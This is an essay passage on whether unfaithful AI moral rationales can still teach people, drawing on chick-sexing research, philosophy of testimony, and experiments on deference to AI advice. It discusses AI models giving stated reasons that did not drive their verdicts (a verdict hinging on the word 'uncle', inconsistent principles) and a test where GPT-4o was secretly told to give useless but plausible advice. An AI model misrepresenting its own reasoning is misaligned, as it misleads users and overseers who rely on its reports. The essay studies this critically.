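Cushman's argument requires behavior that contains information and someone who knows enough to extract it. Language models plausibly supply both. Developers train them on a vast amount of human writing and then on people's ratings of their answers, so their verdicts reflect many human judgments. A model trained on so much text is also well placed to give a respectable reason rather than a silly one, even without access to its own workings. On Cushman's account, explaining your own behavior and explaining someone else's are much the same inference. This fits the finding by Mayne and colleagues that explanations from another family of models helped observers nearly as much as a model's own.

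But the verdicts contain information about what people judge to be right, which may differ from what is right. An infant who crawls over an edge gets hurt whatever anyone thinks about it, whereas training rewards a model for verdicts that people accept. If those people share a prejudice, the model's verdicts will contain it, and an invented reason can make the prejudice look like a principle. Cushman concedes a version of this problem for humans, since evolution favors whatever helped people to survive and reproduce, and many human traditions are morally abhorrent.

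Another difficulty is the lack of feedback. Weinberg and Weinberg (2020), in *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions*, argue that people can correct their intuitions about tasks like driving to work, which they do often and with clear results, but have much less chance to do so with choices like whom to marry or how to save for retirement. Many moral decisions also provide little feedback. A seller who takes the $300 may never find out what harm this did to the uncle, and the AI that gave the advice is even less likely to.

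A model is also not bound by its reasons in the way that Summers, and Altay and Mercier, describe. A reason it gave earlier in a conversation is still part of the text it is working from and may influence what it writes next, but it faces no social consequences for giving someone else a different reason. GPT-5.2 appealed to a principle of not taking active measures, yet it swerved when the men and women changed places.

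The reason can still bind the reader. A seller who accepts that a better offer does not cancel a promise has also accepted a reason to keep agreements with strangers, and may notice the inconsistency of breaking one the next time the buyer is a stranger. So the person who adopts the reason could gain the benefit that Summers describes, even if the AI never acts on it.

Some of the harm would also fall on the reader. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* argues that rationalization typically leads to unwarranted confidence and hinders a productive exchange of reasons. In the laptop case, the seller might reply that the uncle has already released them from the promise. An AI that based its verdict on the word "uncle" would then have to find another reason for the same verdict, and the seller could spend a long time refuting reasons that the verdict never depended on.

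### Sexing day-old chicks

A study of poultry workers illustrates how a rule drawn from someone's verdicts can teach. Egg producers want to remove male chicks as soon as they hatch, but the visible differences between the sexes, such as the rooster's comb, take about a month to appear. Professional sexers therefore look at a tiny bump, called the bead, inside the chick's vent. They can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy.

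Chicken sexing has a reputation for being impossible to explain. Horsey (2002) writes in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers say in many cases they don't know how they decide. He quotes one who recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to put the skill into words. They observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important region in each of 18 published photographs. They then compared the circled regions and noticed that the male beads were convex, while the female ones were flat or concave. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it was diagnostic.

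They turned this into one sheet of instructions that took about a minute to read. In it, they explained where to find the bead and described male beads as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and female beads as either flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree.

To test the sheet, they recruited 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chick sexing. Everyone classified the 18 photographs, half of male chicks and half of female chicks, without being told which answers were right. The participants from one university then read the instructions, while those from another did not, and both groups classified the same photographs again in a different order. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years' experience, also took the test.

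| | Correct on the 18 photographs |
|---|---|
| Instructed novices, before reading | 60.5% |
| Instructed novices, after reading | 84% |
| Uninstructed novices, first attempt | 59.0% |
| Uninstructed novices, second attempt | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% |

Practice is unlikely to explain the improvement, given the uninstructed group's results. The groups came from different universities and were not randomly assigned, but they started at almost the same level.

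The result does not mean that a minute's reading made novices better than professionals at the job. The photographs came from articles about rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. On the job, professionals can also squeeze a live chick to change the shape of the bead.

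A more serious limitation is that the researchers worked out the rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test. The novices had not been told the answers, so they had not memorized them. But the rule had an advantage on these photographs that it would not have on others, and the experiment cannot show how large that advantage was.

### Whether the rule described the experts

Carlson, the expert, showed the researchers where to look, and they found the contrast in shape, so the instructions did not come from him explaining how he decided. He agreed that the contrast was diagnostic, meaning that he thought it separated males from females, but he could have thought so without having used it himself.

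The instruction probably captured part of what the experts were doing. They said they looked at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". After instruction, the novices also came to find the same photographs difficult as the professionals did, and the correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each photograph rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

But two groups can make the same mistakes for different reasons. In one photograph of a female chick, the angle made a concave bead look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong. Such a photograph can mislead both people who rely on a rule and people who rely on their memory of thousands of chicks.

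The professionals also said they matched chicks to "types". One put the number at 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were more than 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar concluded that the simple contrast is probably enough for the common cases, and that experts need to recognize particular types when the contrast isn't visible. The rule therefore described the experts' judgment faithfully for many chicks and incompletely for the rest.

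The same instructions would have improved the novices' scores just as much if the experts had really been going by some other feature that usually accompanies a round bead. The instructions worked because bead shape was a good guide to a chick's sex. The researchers could check this, because someone can cut open a doubtful chick and look. The sexers also got plenty of feedback. One hatchery in the 1960s paid them a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. An AI that offers a moral reason has no comparable way of checking it.

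Biederman and Shiffrar also give a rule for sorting seven tanks into the four from NATO countries and the three from the Warsaw Pact. If the back of the turret is completely curved, the tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact. The rule sorts all seven correctly, but a curved turret does not make a tank a Warsaw Pact tank, and NATO could have built a tank with a curved turret the following year.

### A rationale as a rule fitted to verdicts

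A learner can treat a moral rationale the same way, as a rule that fits the AI's verdicts to some extent. How much it helps depends on how often the verdicts are right and how often the rule agrees with them.

Suppose every new case has two possible verdicts, one of which is correct. Let *v* be the share of new cases the AI would judge correctly, and *a* the share on which the rule gives the same verdict as the AI. The learner cannot consult the AI and always follows the rule.

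When the rule agrees with the AI, the learner is right if the AI is right. When it disagrees, the learner is right if the AI is wrong, since there are only two options. If the errors are independent, meaning that the rule is just as likely to disagree with a correct verdict as with an incorrect one, then:

learner's accuracy = *av* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*)

If an AI is right 90% of the time and a rule agrees with it 80% of the time, a learner who follows the rule has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the rule agrees with the AI only 60% of the time, the learner's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

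Now compare these learners with a novice who has seen the AI's verdicts but not its reasons, and who gets 65% of new cases right. The first rule improves on the novice by nine percentage points. The second makes the learner seven points worse, although it comes from an AI that is right nine times out of ten and agrees with that AI more often than not. To break even, the rule would have to agree with the AI on about 69% of cases:

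*a* = (0.65 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.6875

A less accurate AI raises this threshold. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, no rule with independent errors could bring the learner up to the novice's 65%, because even perfect agreement with the AI would make the learner right only 60% of the time.

Experiments on predicting a model's answers from its explanations come close to measuring *a*. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes one with both human users and AI judges. But to measure *a* itself, people would have to apply only the stated reason, and in these experiments they can also draw on what they already know about the subject or the model.

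### How a learner can surpass the AI

With independent errors, a learner can never do better than an AI that is right more than half the time. The rule will disagree with more correct verdicts than incorrect ones, simply because there are more of them. Without that assumption, the result depends on where the disagreements fall. Each disagreement with a wrong verdict gains the learner a correct answer, and each disagreement with a right verdict loses one:

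learner's accuracy = *v* + (share of cases where the rule corrects the AI) − (share where it spoils a correct verdict)

The learner therefore surpasses the AI whenever more than half of the disagreements are corrections. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the possible results are:

| Agreement with the AI (*a*) | Worst case | Independent errors | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
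| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

A learner who follows a rule that agrees with the AI on 80% of cases will do better than the novice, who is right 65% of the time, even in the worst case. If the rule agrees with the AI on only 60% of cases, the learner could do better or worse than the novice. If the rule disagrees with the AI on 10% of cases, and these are exactly the cases the AI gets wrong, the learner is always right.

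If a rationale is unfaithful, the AI's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of whether the stated rule disagrees with its verdict. The rule disagrees with the AI when the stated reason supports one verdict and the hidden factor supports the other, and there is no reason to expect the AI to be wrong equally often in those cases and in the rest.

In 100 hypothetical sales, the seller gets a better offer and, by assumption, should turn it down only if there is an agreement with the original buyer. In 80 of them, the buyer is either a relative with an agreement or a stranger without one. In ten, the buyer is a stranger with an agreement, and in the other ten, a relative without one. An AI that goes by kinship gets 80 cases right. A learner who follows the AI's rationale about promises gets all 100 right, whereas the formula with independent errors would have predicted 68.

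If the two factors are reversed, the AI goes by the agreement but tells sellers that they should not let down their family. Now the AI gets all 100 cases right and the learner gets 80. The rule matches the AI's answers in 80% of cases in both versions, so we can't tell from that figure whether the learner has improved on the AI or lost something the AI got right.

### Where the hidden factor and the stated reason part

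In both versions of the laptop example, the stated reason and the hidden factor agree on 80 cases, and a learner who saw only those would do equally well with either rationale. In the other 20, the learner is better off without the hidden factor if it is irrelevant. But if it ought to count, the learner fails in the cases where it matters, as a novice sexer would with a rare type of chick whose bead doesn't indicate its sex.

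An unfaithful rationale also makes these cases harder to spot. Weinberg and Weinberg describe a worker who sees older colleagues saving little for retirement and, without realizing that this is the cause, finds reasons to do the same. The older colleagues can rely on generous pensions, but the younger worker's pension is probably smaller. This difference would be easier to notice if the worker knew the idea came from those colleagues. The invented reasons may sound sensible, but they don't reveal it.

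The level of agreement also depends on which cases the learner sees. Suppose GPT-5.2's answers to the driving dilemma reflect a stable tendency to spare women. If the men are always straight ahead, the principle of not taking active measures predicts all of its choices. If the women are straight ahead half the time, the principle predicts only half of them. A test of what people had learned from the laptop rationales would have the same weakness if it used only relatives with agreements and strangers without them. Learners would get full marks whether they had picked up the rule about promises or the rule about family.

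## Whether a teacher can pass on reasons it does not hold

A seller who follows the laptop rationale may judge new sales better than the AI that wrote it. But the AI never relied on the promise itself, so it is less clear that the seller now knows anything about promises or understands why breaking one is wrong. Philosophers who study testimony, which means learning from what other people tell us, debate a human version of this problem. They disagree about whether a speaker can give a hearer knowledge that the speaker lacks.

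### The creationist teacher

A traditional answer is no. If your friend doesn't know when the train leaves, you can't learn it just from what they tell you. On this view testimony works like memory, which preserves knowledge but doesn't create it. Lackey (1999) rejected the comparison in *Testimonial knowledge and transmission* and argued that testimony can create knowledge too.

Lackey's best-known example is Stella, a fourth-grade teacher and devout Christian who believes in creationism on faith. Stella admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and thinks a teacher's job is to present what the evidence supports. So she consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and seem to come to know it, although Stella doesn't know it herself, because knowledge requires belief.

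*On Testimony and Transmission* (Carter and Nickel, 2014) states the principle that Lackey argues against: a hearer knows something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. The paper also explains why a simpler counterexample would fail. Rupert has laryngitis, so his eight-year-old son phones the internet provider and repeats the instructions without understanding them, and Rupert fixes the router. A defender of the principle can reply that the boy was only relaying someone else's words, like an answering machine. That reply does not apply to Stella, because she explains the claim and endorses it in her role as a teacher.

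Like Stella, the laptop AI gives a reason that is not the one behind its own verdict. But Stella's lessons follow the evidence even though her beliefs do not, so she would have taught something else if the fossils had supported the opposite conclusion. The AI recommends selling to the uncle whether or not there is an agreement, and without one it would presumably give some other reason.

### Whether someone earlier has to know

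Paul Faulkner, another philosopher of testimony, accepts that Stella lacks the knowledge but thinks this proves little. Biologists know that humans evolved, and Stella passes on what they know. Faulkner therefore requires only that someone in the chain of speakers has the knowledge. Lackey thinks instead that the children know because Stella's statements are reliable, not because they inherit knowledge from a biologist.

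To settle this, Carter and Nickel looked for a chain in which nobody believes the claim. They began with a creationist researcher who finds remarkable fossils, writes a report on what they prove by scientific standards, and shows it only to Stella. This example has three weaknesses:

- Any introductory textbook would have told Stella the same thing, so there is still a knowledgeable source behind her.
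- Stella might teach whatever the school requires, in which case the children are right only by luck. If they have separate grounds for trusting the school, their knowledge doesn't come from testimony alone.
- Stella's statement could be short for "according to the scientists, humans evolved", which she does know.

Their improved version involves three devout physicists. A religious foundation funds them unconditionally, and they expect to show that a predicted particle does not appear. One of them observes it. *Nature* sends the paper to the other two, who repeat the experiment and confirm the result. None of the three believes it, because it contradicts their religion. Stella, who doesn't believe it either, chooses to teach it in an elective physics class. No textbook contains the result, the school did not require her to teach it, and "according to the physicists, the particle exists"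 would be false. Yet her students seem to learn that the particle exists.

Tyler Burge replies to such cases that the knowledge belongs to the chain as a whole, as it may when no single mathematician understands all of a long proof. Carter and Nickel worry that this reply is dogmatic. An instrument that displays its readings in words can give its users knowledge, and nobody feels the need to say that the instrument knows anything.

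The case is persuasive, but it removes only belief from the chain. The physicists still ran a proper experiment, and two experts replicated it. Learners may not need anyone earlier in the chain to have known the claim, but they do seem to need it to have been tested by a method that would have exposed a mistake.

### Who knew it before the model

Many people have known that a better offer doesn't cancel a promise, and have written it down. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) says that language models reliably transmit what people have already reasoned out, without access to why it is well founded. Faulkner's requirement is therefore easy to meet for a familiar principle, and the AI's role is close to that of Rupert's son.

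A new rationale is harder to trace to people who already knew it. Suppose the seller's advertisement overstated the laptop's battery life, the uncle agreed to buy it on that basis, and the seller asks whether the agreement still binds them both. The AI combines a point about promises with a point about deception, perhaps in a new way. The people who wrote about promises and those who wrote about deception each knew only their own part. The developer's raters may have approved similar answers, but they never saw this one. Burge could say that all these people know the conclusion collectively, but none of them has checked that the parts fit together.

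Training on human writing may not be enough. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits what people have said but not their standing as testifiers. On this view, the model's history supports what it writes only if training preserves the correction that kept the original statements tied to their subject. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than its sources or its "defeaters", the facts that would cancel a claim. If so, a model could reproduce the way people argue from promises but miss the exceptions, such as the uncle's telling the seller to take the better offer.

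The physicists' results had been replicated, but usually nobody has checked a newly written moral rationale before the learner reads it, so the learner has to check it.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Knowing that the seller should keep the agreement, and even knowing that the promise is why, may fall short of moral understanding. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats moral understanding as a set of six abilities. Someone who understands why a moral claim is true accepts the claim and the reason for it, and can also do the following in suitable circumstances:

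| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation | Follow the point that a better offer does not cancel a promise |
| Explain it in their own words | Tell a friend why the extra $100 doesn't settle the matter |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Hear about the promise and conclude that the seller should keep it |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Judge a landlord who promised a flat to one tenant and then got a higher offer |
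| Supply the reason, given the conclusion | Hear that the seller should keep the agreement and identify the promise as the reason |
| Supply a similar reason, given a similar conclusion | Hear that the landlord acted wrongly and identify the broken promise |

A test of the teaching effect mainly measures the fourth ability.

Hills compares these abilities to know-how. People don't learn to swim by listening to an explanation, and testimony usually can't pass on moral understanding either, because the hearer has to develop the abilities through practice. She mainly criticizes "pure" moral testimony, a bare verdict such as "it is wrong to eat animals", and has no objection to taking advice and critically assessing it. Hills could therefore welcome the reasons an AI gives, provided that the reader critically assesses them.

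Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that this set of abilities is too narrow, and that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. On Sliwa's view, a speaker can convey an instance of understanding by conveying enough knowledge. Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, tests the two views with an example in which an ethicist, Emily, tells a first-year student, Peter, that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. Croce argues against Sliwa that Peter could accept this and many other facts on trust without seeing how anyone can steal words. Similarly, a patient can learn from a doctor that acid reflux worsens asthma, and why, without following the explanation.

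But Croce also thinks Hills is too strict. If Peter already has the idea of intellectual property, he may see the connection just by making sense of Emily's sentence. Croce calls this "easy" understanding and holds that testimony can convey it to a hearer with the right background. The promise rationale is among the easiest moral explanations. An adult who has made and relied on promises could probably grasp it at once, while a young child might only learn to repeat it.

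### What the hearer already understands

Boyd (2019), in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, gives the hearer's background a larger role. In Boyd's example, Sarah understands that hitting her sister is wrong because it causes pain, but she has never considered her brother's pain and hits him to get a toy. Her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong. Sarah can connect this to what she already understands about her sister, and so comes to understand why she shouldn't hit her brother.

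Boyd calls such testimony "cooperative" because the speaker's work and the hearer's earlier thinking both help to justify the result. The hearer must grasp a closely related claim and the reasons for it, and must regard the speaker as trustworthy. A seller who understands why breaking a promise to drive a friend to the airport would be wrong could learn about the laptop in this way.

An AI fits this account badly. Boyd assumes, without arguing for it, that a speaker must know something to pass on knowledge of it, and Stella puts that assumption in doubt. A contrasting example in the same paper fits better. A logic student stuck on a proof asks a professor for help, and the professor suggests assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. The student finds the proof and understands it. Boyd points out that the suggestion would have worked equally well if the professor had been saying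 the first thing that came to mind, or if it had come from a fellow student who was terrible at logic. Boyd counts the suggestion as a cause of the student's understanding but not as its source, because it doesn't justify what the student now believes. Someone who wants to judge new cases better may need only a cause of understanding.

### A principle in place of a theory

In *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, Malfatti (2019) argues that a speaker can intentionally produce understanding that the speaker lacks, as long as there is a theory to convey it. Her version of Stella is Lilith, a high-school teacher who denies that humans are warming the planet. At the principal's request, Lilith reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and teaches a seminar on them.

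The argument depends on separating the theory from what it explains. According to Malfatti, to understand a theory a person must know its claims, see how they are related, reason from them, use them to make predictions, and be able to say what the world would be like and what mechanisms would be at work if the theory were true. None of this requires believing the theory, and Lilith can do all of it. On a school trip, for example, she could point to a retreating glacier and work out when the ice will be gone.

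But Lilith doesn't understand climate change itself. Some philosophers would say this is because her beliefs about its causes are false. Others would say it is because she holds a view she can't defend against the rival theory she knows, or against nearly all the experts. Her students have neither problem. They learn that theory from her and, since they assume that a teacher means what she says, they also believe it, which is all that Lilith was missing.

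Malfatti adds a case to answer the objection that climate scientists already had this understanding. Lilith's sister tells her that rats are multiplying in southern India, a change scientists have ignored. Lilith works out that, if the theory is right, rising heat and water shortages could be killing off the cats that eat the rats. If she is correct, then when she explains this in class, her students are the first people to understand why there are so many rats.

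Malfatti limits her claim to empirical phenomena, but a moral principle might play part of the role that a theory plays in her account. The principle behind the laptop advice is that an agreement binds unless waived or outweighed. An AI could state this principle, draw inferences from it and apply it to a stranger when asked what it implies, while its own verdicts still depended on the word "uncle". Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* draws a matching distinction between recognizing which reasons support an act and being disposed to act on them. An AI that only recognized the reasons would be a moral counterpart to Lilith. If it couldn't apply the principle on request, it would be more like Rupert's son.

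The parallel weakens in two places. People can check a climate prediction against measurements, but they can check the verdicts of a principle about promises only against other moral judgments. The learner must also judge what counts as "outweighed", because the principle doesn't settle whether the seller may break the agreement in order to pay for urgent medicine.

What is missing is also harder to supply in moral teaching. Lilith's students take the theory on trust, and most people would think that reasonable in a science class. But a learner who takes a moral principle on trust defers on the kind of question Hills thinks people should work out for themselves. Boyd discusses a similar worry from Andreas Mogensen. If Danielle's friend tells her that a war is unjust and why, and she trusts the friend on both points, she seems no less dependent than if she had been told only that it is unjust.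 Jones and Schroeter (2014) are more optimistic, holding that testimony can transfer knowledge of moral reasons and that people can then act for those reasons. Hills accepts the first claim but not the second.

A principle therefore works best as a link between the AI and the learner when the learner already accepts it. Many sellers believe in keeping promises but have never thought of a price agreed over dinner with a relative as a promise. The AI can show how the principle applies, as Lilith does with the rats, and the commitment to it comes from the seller.

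### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that machines can testify about morality or anything else. They build on Robert Brandom's view that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it and acting consistently with it. On this view, a two-year-old who says the house is on fire, but has no idea that this is a reason to leave, does not understand the claim well enough to assert it. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot make such commitments because they cannot bear responsibility for what they do. They conclude that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything until a human vouches for it.

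They compare AI output to the squawks of Brandom's parrot, whose trainer has taught it to say "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor, but the parrot has not described anything. They allow that a person with a record of sound judgment may be entitled to vouch for a machine after watching it perform reliably for long enough, even without knowing how it works.

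Other philosophers accept part of this and draw a milder conclusion. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces the usual refusal to count machines as testifiers to the assumptions that they lack intentions, cannot be held responsible for what they say, and cannot be objects of trust. Freiman proposes a separate category of "AI-testimony" that doesn't require human-like agency. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) holds that AI systems don't speak cooperatively, as ordinary assertion requires, but may transmit knowledge in another way. Even Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", accepts that discovering the voice is automated need not undermine a passenger's belief about the train.

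Vouching is especially difficult in ethics. Anyone can check what the parrot says by looking at what it is looking at, but to vouch for an AI's moral verdicts, a person has to know which of them are right, and someone who can tell that needs the AI less.

The best reply to Sparrow and Flenady is that people can learn moral truths without anyone vouching for them. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish learning by deference from learning by "inspiration". Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window so that she sees for herself. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, draws a similar line between transmission, which gives second-hand knowledge, and propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge. Inspiration can work even when the speaker is insincere. In another example from Landes and colleagues, Rahij greets Sonja with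 their running joke that she has messed up her statistics, and she thinks back over her draft and realizes that she has. The paper concludes that people can learn moral truths from an AI in this way whether or not it believes anything.

Sparrow and Flenady could accept much of this. A seller who has thought about the promise, and is ready to defend keeping it, has made a commitment that the machine could not make. Their objection applies to a seller whose only justification is that the AI said so. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett investigate empirically how often real users are in that position.

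### After the learner finds out

Suppose the seller keeps the agreement and later finds, by varying the prompt, that the verdict depends on the word "uncle" and not on the promise.

The seller had probably concluded from the original rationale that the promise is a reason to sell to the uncle, and also that the promise is why the AI gave its advice. The experiment refutes the second conclusion. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, argues that a model's statements about itself are evidence for what they report only if they meet conditions of reference and causation. The AI did not rely on the promise, so such reliance could not have caused the rationale, which therefore fails the causation condition as a self-report but doesn't have to meet it as an argument. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) objects that people accept what AI systems say about facts and reasoning while dismissing what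 they say about their inner states. There is good reason to treat the two differently here, because the seller can examine the argument without examining the AI.

Whether a learner who stops trusting the teacher keeps the first conclusion depends on why they accepted it. In Boyd's account, if Sarah stopped trusting her mother's moral advice, she would give up the belief about her brother and lose the understanding built on it. The logic student would still understand the proof even after losing all trust in the professor.

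A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this works when a belief has both kinds of support. Three sellers start out undecided, with even odds that they should keep the agreement. Weighing the argument on its merits triples the odds. Trusting the AI's verdict multiplies them by four, because a trusting seller thinks the AI is four times as likely to recommend keeping the agreement if that is right than if it is wrong. If the two kinds of support are independent:

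odds after the advice = odds before × 3 (for the argument) × 4 (for the verdict)

Once the sellers learn that the verdict depended on the word "uncle", they should think the AI was equally likely to give it whether it was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.

| What the seller relied on | Confidence before finding out | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's verdict only | 80% | 50% |
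| The argument only | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 92% | 75% |

The first seller has lost their support for keeping the agreement but has gained no evidence against it, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they should have taken the $300. The third seller is probably the most realistic case, and should become less confident without changing their mind.

Real beliefs don't come with these numbers. The third seller may have found the argument convincing partly because an AI they trusted had offered it, in which case the 3 was too high and they should weigh the argument again. A seller may also mistake feeling convinced for having checked the argument, and the version about greed would have felt convincing too. Some of what the seller learned may be factual. If the AI added that the uncle had surely turned down other laptops by now, the seller had only the AI's word for it and should drop that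 belief until they have asked him.

If Lilith's students found out what she really thinks, they could still explain the theory and apply it to glaciers. But they believed it because they assumed that she did, so the discovery would threaten the belief she had given them. They could recover by learning that she had worked from climate scientists' reports. The seller has no such reports and has to rely on their own judgment about promises.

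### What the learner cannot check

Boyd's logic student is safer than any moral learner in one respect, because no further information can make a valid proof invalid. A further fact can overturn an everyday moral argument even when its premises are true and support its conclusion.

Suppose the seller had mentioned in the prompt that the laptop sometimes gets too hot to touch, but the AI's rationale deals only with the promise. The seller checks that argument, correctly finds nothing wrong with it, and hands over a dangerous laptop without a warning. Someone who already knew to look for the danger would have noticed that it was missing from the rationale, but a person who needs moral advice is less likely to know to look for it.

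Some evidence suggests that models miss such details. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes an experiment that hid the morally relevant features of new scenarios among irrelevant ones. Several models did significantly worse than humans, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at identifying the relevant features. That model dates from early 2025 and has several successors, so the size of the problem may have changed.

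A faithful rationale could also leave out the heat, if the AI ignored it when reaching the verdict. But the seller could then tell what the AI had and hadn't weighed. With an unfaithful rationale, the seller can't tell whether the AI overlooked the heat, considered it and thought it unimportant, or relied on it without mentioning it. The experiment with the prompt helps a little, because the seller now knows to ask whether kinship ought to count.

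## What people take from AI moral advice, the reasons or the verdict

A seller who relies only on the AI's verdict learns nothing from its rationale. If most people read AI advice this way, the rationales teach them nothing, and it makes no difference to them whether the rationales are faithful.

Psychologists can test this by keeping the recommendation the same, changing or removing the reasons, and seeing whether people's answers shift by a different amount. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* reports three UK experiments by Landes and colleagues that build up to such a test. Their everyday dilemmas include the one about the laptop and the uncle. The researchers told GPT-4o to write advice arguing for both sides of each dilemma. All its rationales were post-hoc because the researchers had chosen the verdict beforehand.

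In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice, and answered on a slider from −50 (the self-interested option) to 50 (the altruistic one). Those who got self-interested advice answered about 13 points lower than those who got altruistic advice. Some participants believed ChatGPT had written the advice, and others believed it came from Frederick Shields, supposedly a philosophy PhD. Participants rated Shields as more reliable, but they were no more persuaded by the advice when it was attributed to him.

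### An adviser with a bad record

The second experiment, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's record matters. Participants first gave their own answer to the laptop dilemma or to one about a used car. They then asked questions of "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give either useful advice or useless advice that looked useful. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants noticed the difference, rating the useful version's advice at 38.0 and the useless version's at −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50.

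AdviceAI then appeared to advise them on the original dilemma, using the same texts as in the first experiment whichever version they had met. The regression that Landes and colleagues report implies these average shifts on the slider:

| | Altruistic advice | Self-interested advice |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser with a good record | +6.2 | −17.6 |
| Adviser with a bad record | +11.5 | −17.6 |

When the adviser had a good record, the two kinds of advice moved people about 24 points apart. Within the statistical margin, a bad record could have narrowed this gap by about five points, but not by much more. The researchers chose these two dilemmas partly because the advice on them had worked in the first experiment, so the shifts are probably larger than usual.

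So earned trust doesn't explain why people followed AdviceAI's advice. They may have weighed its reasons, or they may have been ready to adopt any recommendation that looked reasonable.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The third experiment tried to separate these two possibilities. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI and received advice to take the self-interested option. One group got the same reasons as before. In the laptop case, these included the fair market price, the uses of an extra $100 and the likelihood that the uncle would understand.

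A second group got a recommendation to sell for more money without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make the text equally long. A third group read that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favored the higher price.

| Advice to take the self-interested option | Average shift |
|---|---|
| With good reasons | −9.9 |
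| With no reasons | −6.9 |
| With absurd reasons | +6.9 |

Landes and colleagues report the last two figures directly, and the first follows from the average they give for the first two groups combined. Good reasons did not make the advice significantly more persuasive than a bare recommendation, while absurd reasons shifted people's judgments against it.

The difference wasn't significant, but the reasons may still have had an effect. The best estimate is that they added about three points, and a rough calculation from the published statistics gives a margin of about four points either way. They could have added nothing or doubled the effect of the recommendation. Still, on the best estimate, the bare recommendation produced about 70% of the shift that the reasoned advice did.

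Participants' own reports gave a different impression. Those who received good reasons rated the justification more highly than those who received none, and were more likely to say it had made them rethink their answer. Asking users whether they found an AI's reasons helpful is therefore a poor way to find out what effect the reasons had.

### Whether this is deference

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice one piece at a time, looking for anything obviously wrong and moving towards the recommendation if they find nothing. The researchers compare this to glancing over AI-written code and deciding it seems good enough to try.

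People's reaction against the absurd reasons supports part of this account, because they must have read the reasons to react against them. The researchers had not predicted this reaction, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is, a rationale such as "going back on an agreed price brings seven years of bad luck" might put readers off keeping an agreement before it teaches them to look for one.

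The comparison between good reasons and no reasons is harder to interpret because people who got no reasons from AdviceAI could easily supply their own. The restatement of the laptop dilemma ended with the $300 offer, which is obviously better than $200. The reminder of the offer and the recommendation to take it may have led people to give the money more weight. They would then have been weighing a reason that the AI hadn't stated. A fairer test would use a reason that many readers would miss, such as the danger of selling a laptop that overheats.

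The reasons may also have been unconvincing. The average participant in these two groups started at 25, well on the altruistic side, and the advice argued for self-interest. Someone who considered the claim that the uncle would understand, and rejected it as weak, would have moved no further than someone who never read it. An argument for keeping the promise might have been more convincing, but the third experiment didn't include one.

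Also, no group answered twice without advice, so some of the 6.9-point shift after the bare recommendation could be drift. Drift is unlikely to explain all of it, because people in the second experiment moved in the opposite direction when the advice was altruistic.

### The footbridge, with and without an argument

A second team, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), had already found much the same thing in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, using a more extreme dilemma. One of the dilemmas was whether to push a stranger onto the tracks to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. ChatGPT's moral advice was inconsistent, but it still influenced people who knew that it came from a chatbot.

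Most participants thought they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But in an interview with the University of Southern Denmark, one of the researchers explained that the judgments participants said they would have made also varied with the advice they had read.

The same three researchers then examined whether justification matters, in a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people. Each participant read advice either for or against pushing the stranger, with or without an argument, and attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. That makes eight groups. The preprint, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), gives these shares of people who sided with the sacrifice after reading ChatGPT's advice:

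| ChatGPT's advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| For the sacrifice | 70% | 77% |
| Against the sacrifice | 27% | 23% |
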